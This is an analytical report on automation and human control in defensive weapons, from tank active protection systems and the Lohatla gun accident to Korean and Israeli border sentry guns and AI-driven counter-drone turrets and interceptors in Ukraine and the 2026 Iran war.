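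The example also shows how easily interception rates can mislead. In the larger attack, the battery hit 90% of the rockets it fired at, 60% of the dangerous ones and 18% of all rockets launched. Chomsky writes in *IDF reports 92% interception rate* that Israel's military has reported a 92% success rate for Israeli and American air defences working together. This figure covers missiles and drones and the whole network of defences, so it does not measure Iron Dome alone. Its meaning also depends on whether the military counted rockets that it deliberately let fall.

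### Vehicle systems that act in milliseconds

An armoured vehicle can defend itself with an active protection system. Sensors detect an incoming anti-tank missile or rocket-propelled grenade, and a launcher fires a countermeasure to destroy it or throw it off course. The Soviet Drozd was the first to enter service. The oldest system in SIPRI's survey dates from 1978. Drozd covered only a 60-degree arc in front of the turret, so the crew had to turn the turret to protect another side, which let the tank commander choose which direction to defend.

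Israel's Trophy made even that choice unnecessary. Four radar antennas around the turret cover every direction, and the system swings one of two launchers towards the threat, according to Lappin's *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats*. Lappin dates its service on Israel's Merkava tanks to 2011. The War Zone's *Trophy Armored Vehicle Protection System Gains New Ability To Defeat Drones* gives 2009 as the year Israel began fitting it.

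Published reaction times come mostly from the Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (2016), which SIPRI cites. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 m away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 m. A system from the German company Rheinmetall reportedly reacts in under a millisecond.

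A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, even with no decision to make, and a missile at 300 m/s flies 75 m in that time. If a crew member had to approve each shot, the system could not stop a missile fired from the end of the street, and a veto would also come too late. SIPRI found that all 17 systems in its survey could run the entire engagement without a person. In JNS's *We're supposed to be dead*, an employee of Rafael, which makes Trophy, recalls that the soldiers in Trophy's first combat interception knew someone had fired at them but did not understand why they were still alive.

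A tank crew can override Trophy or switch it off, but not in time to stop a particular shot. The crew is nominally on the loop and supervises the system over minutes or hours, but it is out of the loop for each shot. This falls short of the official US definition of supervision, which requires a chance to stop the engagement in time.

Human control then depends on the decision to switch the system on and on where people nearby are positioned. Many of these systems use explosive rounds, which can kill people standing next to the vehicle. Infantry often walk close to tanks, partly to protect them from ambushes, so a commander has to keep the soldiers at a distance or accept a risk to them. Civilians in the street have not been briefed on the danger. When mounted on an unmanned vehicle, Trophy shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator, according to published details that SIPRI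 collected.

The best official figure for Trophy's success comes from live-fire tests in Germany in 2021. The Israeli defence ministry reported an interception rate "well above 90 percent", according to Israel Hayom's *Germany, Israel complete live-fire tests on tank defense system* (2021). The ministry was one of the two that ran the tests and has an interest in the product, and conditions on a test range are more predictable than in a city. In the 2014 Gaza war, Israel reported far fewer losses of armoured vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006, and Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties. JNS puts its total operating time since 2011 at more than a million hours, but how often it fired when there was no threat would be a more useful measure of the risk to people nearby.

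The US Army long hesitated over this risk. The United States had pioneered active protection systems but had never formally fielded one by the time of SIPRI's 2017 survey. A general told Defense Daily (*Army Considering Vehicle Active Protection Systems in Light of Recent Safety Advances*) that the Army had wanted the technology to become safer and more reliable first. American officials were still raising safety problems in August 2016 (Aftergood 2016). A year later the Army was hurrying to fit Trophy to its Abrams tanks and to test two competing systems on other vehicles, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. SIPRI thought the spread of anti-tank missiles and concern about Russia had probably changed the Army's mind.

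### The gun accident at Lohatla, 2007

If people have no time to stop a weapon, its physical limits must stop it. An accident in South Africa shows what can happen when those limits fail, although the gun was not choosing its own targets.

On 12 October 2007, soldiers at the army's combat training centre at Lohatla were firing eight twin-barrelled Oerlikon 35 mm anti-aircraft guns at targets on the ground. The guns stood in a line, 20 m apart. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. According to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the repaired gun then swung to the left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

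Lekota said that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. That would be at least 7,200 rounds a minute, seven times the rate of the newer 35 mm guns in MANTIS, so the figure can't be right. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. Either way, the crews along the line had almost no time to react.

At first, people suspected the computer. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, quoted Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on air defence upgrades in the 1990s, as saying that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. He had also heard that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control of this model. But according to Lekota, the crews had set all eight guns to manual that day. In manual mode, a crew points the gun at the target and clamps it so that it cannot turn. In electric mode,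 the gun is not clamped, and a computer keeps it within preset boundaries.

The military inquiry reported in January 2008 that the cause was mechanical. A connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive had broken, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and new acceptance tests. The board and the police ruled out software and human negligence as causes.

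Young still thought that someone had been negligent, because the information he had suggested that the gun lacked its end-stops, physical blocks that keep it from turning outside a safe arc. The two explanations are compatible, since the broken part can explain why the gun turned and missing end-stops would explain why it turned so far. Neither does much to explain why the clamp did not hold. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, asked about the gun's other safety pins in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, when a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, had still not published the full findings. The technical investigators did present their methods at a conference, where Kirsten's *Accident investigation* (2008) treated the case as a source of lessons for engineers.

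According to the published evidence, the weapon at Lohatla was broken and in manual mode, although people sometimes describe the incident as a robot weapon turning on its operators. If so, a rule requiring human approval of targets would not have helped the soldiers beside it, but a steel block might have.

### Why vehicle systems have met so little opposition

Trophy involves people less in each shot than any other weapon described so far, yet critics of autonomous weapons have mostly not objected to such systems. For example, in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for American law to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, so that an operator has time to think. The group exempts active protection systems and C-RAM, on the grounds that physics sets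 the time available and that the target is a projectile already in flight.

The nature of the target justifies these systems much better than the speed of the engagement does. Speed could also be used to excuse a gun that had to shoot a person within half a second, and few people would accept that. For C-RAM, the argument from speed is also partly wrong, since crews in Iraq approved engagements and many mortar shells would allow a five-second pause. Most people accept Trophy because it fires at a grenade that is about to kill the crew. Requiring human control over that shot would not return the decision to a person, because no person could react in time.

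A mistake also does less damage. Trophy can kill someone standing beside the tank, but it cannot bring down an airliner many miles away.

These are good reasons to accept the lack of approval for each shot, but they don't justify the lack of attention to where the vehicle goes. Stop Killer Robots describes existing defensive weapons as often fixed in place, close to their operators and limited in the types of target they can engage. Trophy fits the last two descriptions, but a tank moves and may take this explosive defence into a crowded street, a far less structured environment than the open sea. SIPRI found that little was known about the doctrine for using active protection systems or their effects on civilians, so the lack of attention may partly reflect a shortage of evidence. The most sustained objections came from the American military, which treated the matter as one of safety engineering.

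The case for automating interception does not extend to firing back. Trophy can calculate where the attacker fired from, and C-RAM can do the same for a mortar. The Pentagon's testing office wrote that this lets a base commander choose a lethal or non-lethal response, and C-RAM's director credited the system with helping soldiers kill or capture attackers. A weapon that automatically fired back at that position would be aiming at people. The attacker may have moved, and a family may live in the building. The incoming round has already landed or been destroyed by then, so the need to react within milliseconds no longer justifies leaving a person out of the decision.

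## Border guns that aim at people

South Korea and Israel have built automated guns to watch a border and shoot people who try to cross it. SIPRI found only three models of these robotic sentries in its 2017 survey, all made in those two countries. As far as published accounts show, a person has so far decided each shot. If such a gun fired by itself, US policy's exception for supervised defensive weapons would not cover it, because the exception is limited to materiel targets. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

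### South Korea's SGR-A1

The South Korean government unveiled the SGR-A1 in September 2006. Samsung Techwin, Samsung's defence company, had developed it for the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the 250 km strip between the two Koreas. Farivar (2006), in *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve*, reported that the government expected to buy 1,000 at $200,000 each.

*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) lists the robot's sensors as three low-light cameras plus heat and motion detectors, which can spot a person two miles away by day and one mile away at night. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) reports that the software distinguishes people from animals and other objects. The robot then tracks the person, alerts a command centre and can issue a spoken warning. Its light machine gun reaches about 800 m, and The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol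 Korean Border* adds that it can also fire rubber bullets.

SIPRI reports that each robot needs at least two people, an operator and a commander. When the robot raises the alarm, the operator takes over, talks to the intruder through the robot's audio equipment and decides whether to fire based on how the intruder reacts.

Sources disagree about where the robot has been used. Army Technology, relying on South Korea's Yonhap news agency, reported trials at a guard post on the southern side of the DMZ. Velez-Green dates these trials to 2010. SIPRI says the army never fielded the robot in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice bans such weapons there, and instead tested it in Iraq and Afghanistan. But one article SIPRI cites is headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". The guard post may have been just outside the zone, which would reconcile Army Technology's account with SIPRI's.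 Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several units were reportedly operational, but by 2017 SIPRI listed the model as retired.

### Whether the SGR-A1 can fire without approval

Velez-Green collected most of the conflicting accounts in the table. The last account comes from a photo caption published by Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons.

| Who gave the account | What they said about firing |
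|---|---|
| Myung Ho Yoo, head of the Samsung team, 2007 | A human should make the final decision |
| Samsung, quoted in a magazine, 2007 | A person must use a key before pressing the fire button |
| Huh Kwang-hak, Samsung spokesperson, 2010 | The robot cannot fire automatically |
| A California Polytechnic report for the US Navy's research office | The robot has an autonomous function |
| Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist | The robot has an autonomous function |
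| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | The robot fires if a human grants the command |

Velez-Green takes Yoo's "should" to imply that the robot can make the decision itself. This is weak evidence, since an engineer explaining a design rule might use the same word. Velez-Green also argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an autonomous mode after the bad press about killer robots. That is a reason to discount Samsung's denials, but it doesn't show they were false.

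The public evidence isn't enough to establish what the robot could do. A machine that can already find and follow a person probably needs little more than different software and an electric trigger to shoot.

DODAAM was open about having designed a later South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, to run the whole engagement alone, including a spoken challenge to the target. According to SIPRI, prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. DODAAM said that all its customers used this mode, but they could still set the gun to fire without supervision.

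### Israel's Sentry Tech

Israel began installing Sentry Tech, made by the Israeli company Rafael, along the Gaza fence in 2007. The guns sit in pillboxes behind folding shields, and a fibre-optic cable connects each gun to an operator. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* reported that a human still had to activate and fire the gun. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) opens by describing sensors that would shoot anything entering a 60 km stretch of border, but then explains that a remote operator authorises the shot.

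Ground sensors, cameras and aircraft help to find people near the fence. StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) adds that soldiers switch on a radar in fog. When the system detects an intruder, a soldier in the control centre opens the top of the tower and brings out the machine gun. Sentry Tech is therefore semi-autonomous at most, because it automates detection but a soldier selects the target and fires remotely.

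That soldier may have a lot to watch. Michigan Public (2016) visited an observation room on the Gaza border where each soldier had three screens with five views each, switching between colour, black-and-white and heat images. Israeli sources have said that approval to kill can take less than two minutes and that crews mostly use the guns for warning shots.

StrategyPage claims that the guns had killed dozens of "terrorists" by 2010. The number may be right, but calling the people killed terrorists does not show that each was a lawful target.

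### The same small area, but a different target

A border gun covers about as little ground as a ship's gun. Phalanx can fire in most directions and is effective to about 1.5 km, which gives an area of up to π × 1.5², or 7 km². A border gun faces one way, so it covers roughly half a circle:

area ≈ ½ × π × range²

According to StrategyPage, the larger Sentry Tech machine gun has a range of 2 km. It therefore covers about 6 km², compared with about 1 km² for the SGR-A1.

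A crew can switch off a border gun as easily as a ship's gun. But a border needs guarding all year, so a gun that fired by itself might stay on for months. The philosopher Robert Sparrow describes weapons with a long gap between release and firing as on a "long leash". He argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that the person who releases such a weapon has little idea whether a particular target will have surrendered by the time it fires.

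Border guns are easier to supervise than guns that defend ships, because people move slowly. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s takes nearly half an hour to get from two miles away, where the SGR-A1 can first detect them, to within range of its gun. Someone running at 4 m/s still takes ten minutes. The main argument for letting Phalanx fire by itself is that nobody could react in time, and that does not apply to a person approaching alone on foot.

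Velez-Green's case for automatic fire rests on harder situations, in which an operator controlling several robots could be too slow, such as when a sniper appears for a moment or waves of soldiers attack at several points. However, the Pentagon's definition lets an operator select a specific group of targets, so one decision could cover a whole wave. The sniper is a better example of the need for automatic fire, but the robot would have to judge very quickly what a person was doing.

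Border guns cannot be limited to their intended targets as reliably as Phalanx, which can use a missile's speed to distinguish it from nearly everything else over the sea. An attacker, a farmer and a deserter walk at the same pace, give off the same heat and may all be heading for the fence. SIPRI found that the sentries recognise targets mainly by heat and movement and so cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers.

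PAX says older defensive weapons have simple target profiles, which help operators understand what might make the weapon fire. The profile "a warm, moving object the size of a person" is also simple enough for any operator to understand, but it describes far more people than the operator may lawfully shoot.

### Why surrender, injury and civilian status are hard to measure

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) identifies this inability to separate lawful from unlawful targets as the critics' core objection to autonomous weapons. The objection has little force against weapons that target missiles, but lawful human targets are harder to identify, partly because of the sensors and partly because the law protects people for reasons that may not be visible.

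The law of war generally allows attacks on members of the armed forces and of organised armed groups. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British organisation Article 36, argues that software cannot capture these categories well because applying them takes judgement about the circumstances. It adds that detecting a firearm would not be enough to identify a lawful target, because civilians carry guns too. If there is doubt, the law requires the attacker to presume that the person is protected.

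Sparrow is more optimistic about identifying enemy troops. He suggests that a machine might do this by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This rule might work on a battlefield where everyone armed is a soldier, but near a village it would also pick out a police officer or a farmer with a shotgun.

Surrender is harder to recognise, because it changes a person's status without changing who they are. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms, and the Human Rights Watch photo shows a test with a "surrendering" soldier. But Sparrow points out that the signals for surrender vary between countries and types of unit. In each case, the person intends to stop fighting and to make that clear to the enemy.

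Raising one's arms can also be a trick. Soldiers who pretend to surrender and then resume firing commit a war crime, but the trick would work very well against a gun that always held its fire when it detected raised arms. A gun that ignored the signal would kill people who were really surrendering. A human guard can also misjudge the signal, but can order the person to stop, lie down or take off a coat, and watch how they respond. An operator can do the same through the SGR-A1's loudspeaker.

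An injured soldier may be unable to give any signal. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that autonomous weapons use optical and infrared cameras to recognise wounded, surrendering or unarmed people, so that they would not need to wear a special marking. This rightly places the burden of identification on the weapon system rather than on the protected person. But a person lying still in long grass could be wounded, asleep or aiming a rifle, and all three may look much alike to an infrared camera. Some wounded soldiers also keep fighting, so detecting an injury does not establish whether the person is protected.

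Computers have become much better at interpreting images since Sparrow wrote, which weakens the part of his argument about perception. How much better they still need to get depends on the standard they are held to. Sparrow considers three standards: what soldiers actually achieve, what soldiers would achieve if they took every reasonable care, and near-perfection. A machine could meet the first standard and still shoot people whom a careful guard would have spared.

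### The argument from an empty zone

Supporters of automatic border guns can reply that a gun does not need to recognise civilians where there are none. Velez-Green argues that this is true of the DMZ, which is so heavily fortified that no civilians live or travel in it. Most North Korean refugees, he writes, go through China, Laos and Thailand instead. Anyone within range is therefore probably a combatant, and he says this is why Samsung's engineers programmed the robot to treat every person in the DMZ as an enemy.

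This would make an empty forbidden zone a structured environment, where location identifies a threat as speed does at sea. SIPRI notes that lawyers disagree about fully automatic fire. Some consider it unlawful because the gun cannot recognise civilians, while others would accept it where nobody could reasonably expect civilians to be present. Velez-Green himself rules it out for the border between the United States and Mexico, where most people who cross are not a military threat.

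Few borders are as empty as the DMZ, but people do enter it. StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008) reported that South Korea, after a year-long test, stopped a plan to replace some guards with sensors and armed robots, partly because the sensors failed to detect refugees and North Korean troops trying to cross. Even a North Korean soldier who crosses is not necessarily attacking. In June 2024, South Korean troops fired warning shots at a group of North Korean soldiers who had crossed the line in the middle of the DMZ. The soldiers went back, and South Korea's military said they had probably crossed by mistake. A gun programmed to treat everyone there as an enemy could have fired on them and started a battle.

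According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the SGR-A1 treats anyone entering the DMZ as an enemy and then asks for an access code. This works like IFF for people and has the same weakness, since a deserter would not know the code and a wounded soldier might not be able to speak. Article 36 warns that in any cleared zone, people would have to show that they are not targets, although the law puts the burden of proof on the attacker.

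The claim that the zone is empty is more clearly false at Gaza. A senior Israeli official quoted by Defense Industry Daily said that "nobody has any business approaching our border fence" and that everyone understood the area was off limits. But the soldiers whom Michigan Public visited could see farmers leading donkeys as well as suspected militants on motorcycles. Protesters have also entered the buffer zone. Socialist Viewpoint, a partisan site, reported in 2010 that a Maltese woman, Bianca Zammit, was hit by gunfire while filming one protest. It was unclear whether the army had ever used the remote guns against demonstrations.

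According to Janes, the Israeli army acquired equipment for dispersing crowds near the fence, including tear gas, a foul-smelling spray and a sonic weapon. This suggests that the army did not regard everyone there as a lawful target. Declaring an area forbidden changes who should be in it, but the people actually there must still be identified before a gun fires at them.

### More sensors in Korea, and the attack of October 2023

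South Korea's later border technology has focused on surveillance. Dominguez and Cazalet's *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems* describes a robot that runs along a rail and software that analyses video and sound. The existing surveillance network had 2,749 malfunctions and errors in the five years to August 2020, or 1.5 a day, according to Yang's *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*. Yang reports that the military had relaxed its requirements after every company failed the tests. An operator can ignore a false alarm, but a gun that fired on the network's alarms would need far better data.

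Israel relied more heavily on remote weapons. The Times of Israel's *Remote patrol* reported that the army had stopped sending routine foot patrols along the southern part of the Gaza fence, because a regular schedule made them easy to ambush. Cameras, remote-controlled guns and unmanned vehicles took their place. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on remote-controlled guns and communications towers, and its fighters broke through the fence in many places.

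The attack showed a disadvantage of requiring approval, since a gun cannot fire once it loses contact with its operator. Sparrow counts the ability to keep working without communications among the main military advantages of autonomous weapons. But autonomy could not have saved guns that the drones had already destroyed. A second communications link and soldiers close enough to take over would also have made the defence less fragile, without having a machine select which people to shoot.

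## Automated defence against drones since 2022

A drone is an object, so shooting one down raises few of the legal problems of a border gun. But a drone can be almost as hard to identify as a person. Older defensive weapons recognise missiles and shells by how they move, but cheap drones move like many things that defenders don't want to shoot down. Ukraine and the United States have turned to guns and interceptors that use cameras, other sensors and artificial intelligence to find and track drones.

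### Why speed and heading stopped working

The Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone, flies to its target and explodes on impact. Russia makes its own versions, called Geran. The propeller-driven model flies at around 200 km/h, about a fifth of the speed of an Exocet missile. As with the slow targets added to Phalanx, a defensive system cannot distinguish it from light aircraft by speed alone.

Smaller drones are harder to identify because they can hover or change direction, and they resemble birds on radar. Radar also detects them later. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat* gives the range of one radar as 18 to 24 miles, falling to about three miles for the smallest class of drone. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers three miles in just under three minutes. Over a town, heading does little to show whether a drone is a threat,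 because almost anything in the air is flying towards something worth defending.

A crew that can tell a target is a drone may still not know whose it is. Ukraine's interceptors are also drones, and Michigan Public notes that the United States has copied the Shahed, so drones of the same shape can belong to either side. In peacetime the owner is often a hobbyist. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2025) reports that more than a million small drones are lawfully registered in the United States and that their owners quite often stray into restricted airspace.

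Russia launched 63,000 attack drones and more than 2,100 missiles at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*. That is an average of about 230 drones a day. At the start of October, President Volodymyr Zelensky spoke of around 500 in a single day, half of them jet-powered, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia takes aim at key Kyiv bridge for second day*.

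Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights when Russia invaded in February 2022, so a crew in Kyiv has the advantage of not having to worry about hitting airliners. Bases in the Gulf and the United States may have to defend themselves under active air routes.

### From fixed parameters to learned classifiers

A fixed parameter is a number that a person chose, such as a minimum speed. An image classifier works differently. Developers collect pictures of drones, birds, aircraft and so on, label each one, and let a program adjust its own internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Shown a new picture, the program produces a score for how much it resembles a drone. In the simplest design, the weapon treats the object as a target if:

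score ≥ threshold

A person still has to choose the classifier's threshold for flagging an object as a drone. Suppose 100 drones and 1,000 birds pass a turret. With a low threshold, the classifier might miss two drones and wrongly flag 20 birds. With a higher threshold, it might miss ten drones but flag only two birds. No setting eliminates both kinds of mistake, and the right balance depends on what else is flying and what a missed drone would hit.

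An officer who knows a gun's speed limits for targets can say in advance whether an object at 250 m/s will qualify, but nobody can list all the pictures that a classifier will score above its threshold. The classifier responds to whatever features distinguished the classes in its training pictures, so "a Shahed" is not the kind of simple target profile that PAX values in older weapons, though it sounds like one. If most of the drones in those pictures appeared against a clear sky, the classifier may perform badly against cloud.

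Developers therefore have to test a classifier by trying it on many examples. If it makes a mistake with probability *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a classifier makes no errors in 300 trials, this shows with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 faultless trials. Recorded images make that many trials practical, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the recordings. A new camera, a snowy winter or an unfamiliar drone can change the error rate. Retraining in effect produces a different classifier, so the old results are only a rough guide to its performance.

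Fixed parameters can also produce errors that their designers do not foresee, as when Patriot's explicit rules led it to classify a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile in 2003. A good enough image can show whether an object is a jet or a missile even when the two have similar speeds and headings. In crowded airspace, learned classifiers will probably make fewer mistakes than fixed speed thresholds, but the mistakes will be harder to predict.

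### Two Ukrainian gun turrets

Sky Sentinel is a Ukrainian turret that carries a heavy machine gun and can rotate 360 degrees. Radar data gives an object's approximate position. A camera then finds the object, and the software classifies it, tracks it and aims ahead of it, allowing for the wind. The radar still supplies position and movement, so the camera supplements the older method.

Accounts of the operator's role differ. Kabachynskyi, in *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones?*, wrote in May 2025 that once soldiers had positioned the turret and connected it to radar, it did everything else, including firing, "all on its own". UNITED24 Media wrote in October 2026 that the operator "simply monitors the system" while the turret aims. The air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said the turrets use artificial intelligence "to eliminate the human factor", according to CNA's *Ukraine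 says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*. He was probably talking about aim rather than taking people out of the decision, since The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* translates a similar remark by him as "eliminated human error", which is what "human factor" commonly means in Ukrainian.

It is therefore unclear whether the operator has to approve each burst or can only stop one. Vesti.bg's *„Небесен страж“ на колела* reports that a vehicle-mounted version has an operator's station with a monitor and a control panel, which the operator would need in either case. At a minimum, a person decides where to put each turret and when to switch it on.

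The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine gives a clearer account of a smaller gun in *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered Khyzhak turret to counter fiber-optic drones on front line* identifies the gun as Khyzhak. It protects soldiers near the front from drones that jamming cannot stop because their pilots steer them through a fibre-optic cable. The turret detects the drone, tracks it and calculates its path, but a human remains in the loop because the operator confirms the engagement by pressing a button. The ministry says more than ten units use Khyzhak but doesn't say how many drones it has destroyed.

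The usefulness of such a button depends on how much time the operator has to press it. Ihnat puts Sky Sentinel's range at a little over 1 km, and Kabachynskyi lists targets flying at up to 800 km/h.

| Speed of the drone or missile | Time to cover the last kilometre |
|---|---|
| 200 km/h | 18 seconds |
| 400 km/h | 9 seconds |
| 800 km/h | 4.5 seconds |

An operator who has 18 seconds can look at a camera picture and decide whether to fire, but one who has 4.5 seconds would probably need to be watching the drone already. Ukrainian air defence units say they have seconds to react to a jet-powered drone, compared with minutes for a propeller-driven one, according to Báo Mới's *Ukraine lần đầu dùng hệ thống súng máy kết hợp AI*. The case for automatic fire is therefore much stronger against the jet-powered drones that Russia began using in large numbers in the summer of 2026 than against the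 drones Sky Sentinel originally faced.

The reported results are encouraging but limited. By May 2025 one prototype had shot down four Shaheds, according to Kabachynskyi. In October 2026 Ihnat said the turrets had shot down jet-powered drones, including the Geran-5, but did not say how many. Kyiv then had more than 12 turrets, and the surrounding region was due to get eight more, according to UNITED24 (2026), the government fundraising platform that helped pay for them. A week before Ihnat's statement, Zelensky had said that Ukraine was shooting down only 57% of jet-powered drones. Ihnat credited fighter aircraft, especially F-16s, with shooting down most of those.

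A gun with a range of 1 km covers about 3 km². Twelve cover less than 5% of Kyiv, and 30, the most the developers say a city would need, would cover about 11%. The turrets can defend particular places, such as the bridges where the air force has put some. UNITED24 says they can detect targets in difficult weather, but the U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) lists bad weather as a weakness and Ihnat says they need favourable conditions. The army and Ihnat are more believable, since UNITED24 was raising money for air defence at the time.

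Automated turrets can endanger friendly aircraft even when no airliners are flying. According to Báo Mới, Ukrainian pilots are so short of missiles that they often have to attack drones with cannon, which brings them closer to debris and ground fire. Kabachynskyi writes that any drone or missile approaching a Ukrainian city "automatically becomes a target". Such targeting is safe only if the turret can recognise Ukraine's own interceptors or somebody keeps them out of its way. Sky Sentinel also fires ordinary bullets rather than the self-destructing rounds used by the land-based Phalanx, so bullets that miss land in the city.

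### Merops: an interceptor that finds its target again

Merops, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, destroys drones with interceptor drones. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt launched the company in 2023. The system consists of a radar, a launcher, a ground control station and small fixed-wing interceptors that fly at up to 280 km/h. Each interceptor has a range of 5 to 20 km and a 2 kg warhead, according to Army Times' *US Army turns to Ukraine-tested drones to counter Iranian UAV threat* (2026).

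The crew decides to launch the interceptor. An operator can then pilot it remotely or let it fly itself, according to a description quoted by Altman (2026) in *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds*. For the last part of the flight, its own sensors can follow the target's heat, radio signals or radar echo. C4ISRNET's *Video shows a Ukrainian unit running down a Russian Shahed* (2026) says that the interceptor homes in this way when jamming cuts its links. Without the link, the operator presumably can't call it off.

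The interceptor needs these sensors to find its target again after a person has chosen it and approved the launch. The interceptor takes just over two minutes to fly 10 km, and in that time a Shahed at 200 km/h moves about 7 km.

If the interceptor finds the drone that a person selected, it has only followed that target, as heat-seeking missiles have done for decades. If several objects are in view and the software picks one, the machine has made part of the choice. This would matter a great deal if it picked a light aircraft or a friendly interceptor chasing the same drone, but hardly at all if it picked another Shahed. The EurAsian Times (2026) reports that Merops uses machine vision for this phase. If so, a learned classifier may be choosing between objects. How Merops handles several objects at once is not public.

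Its success rate is hard to establish, because the people who have given figures counted different things.

| Who | When | Reported result in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Brigadier General Curtis King, US Army | November 2025 | At least 40% of all Shaheds destroyed |
| Twentyfour Industries, which helps produce Merops | By July 2026 | More than 4,000 Russian drones |
| Business Insider | July 2026 | More than 1,000 Shaheds |

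Inside Unmanned Systems reported that Russia had launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones by early 2026. If Ukraine shot down even half of them, King's 40% would be more than 10,000 drones, over twice the number the production partner claims for all types. King may have meant a shorter period or one part of the country. Even the lower figures are impressive for a weapon Ukraine first used in June 2024.

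C4ISRNET also mentions failures, including footage from June 2026 of interceptors failing to stop a Russian drone and a Romanian field test in April that failed because of what the military called "target maneuvering". Speed is another limit. Altman quotes a description of Merops as fast enough to intercept the jet-powered Geran-3, which can exceed 300 km/h. Merops flies at 280 km/h, so it could intercept a Geran-3 flying faster than that only by meeting it from ahead.

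### Merops in the 2026 Iran war

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026, Iran launched Shahed drones at bases and cities around the Gulf. One killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. The United Arab Emirates said that 689 drones had targeted it in the first three days and that 44 had hit the country, according to To Vima's *U.S. Army Sends Ukraine-Tested Drones to Hit Iran’s Drones* (2026). By that count, the defences stopped 94% of the drones, a good result by most standards. An American official quoted by Fortune (2026) called the US response to the drones "disappointing".

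The US Army already had an interceptor called Coyote, which flies towards its target using tracks from a radar on the launch truck. According to RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran’s Drones Carries Warnings for the UK*, it had shot down several drones during an attack in Syria in 2023, though one got through and injured allied Kurdish militiamen. But each Coyote cost about $100,000, and the United States had not deployed it on a large scale.

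Within about eight days of the war's start, the Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors at roughly $15,000 each. In April the Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told Congress that the interceptors had protected American troops. Altman points out that Driscoll did not say how often crews had used them or how many Shaheds they had shot down.

In July, Business Insider reported that American forces had just destroyed a drone with Merops in combat for the first time, in Kuwait. NV's *Ukraine-tested U.S. drone downs Iranian Shahed over Kuwait* dates the interception to the week before 25 July. UATV, summarising the same report, adds that troops had been training with the system since March. This is hard to reconcile with Driscoll's testimony, unless he meant that having the interceptors available had protected troops. The July report is more convincing because it is more specific. It also suggests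 that the Army could buy an interceptor much faster than it could prepare people to use one.

The Army has nevertheless continued to move quickly. It made Merops a programme of record, meaning an official acquisition programme, in 142 days, according to *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* (Newdick, 2026).

### The memorandum of 28 September 2026

Driscoll had blamed a 16-step purchasing process for earlier delays. In a memorandum dated 28 September, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, targeted the approvals required between buying a counter-drone system and using it. "The Department will take down barriers so our warfighters can take down drones," he wrote, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

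The Pentagon's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lists the main changes. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and grant interim, conditional or time-limited approval when testing shows that the danger is low or manageable. If they do not act on a request within 30 days, the person who made it must notify Hegseth's office.

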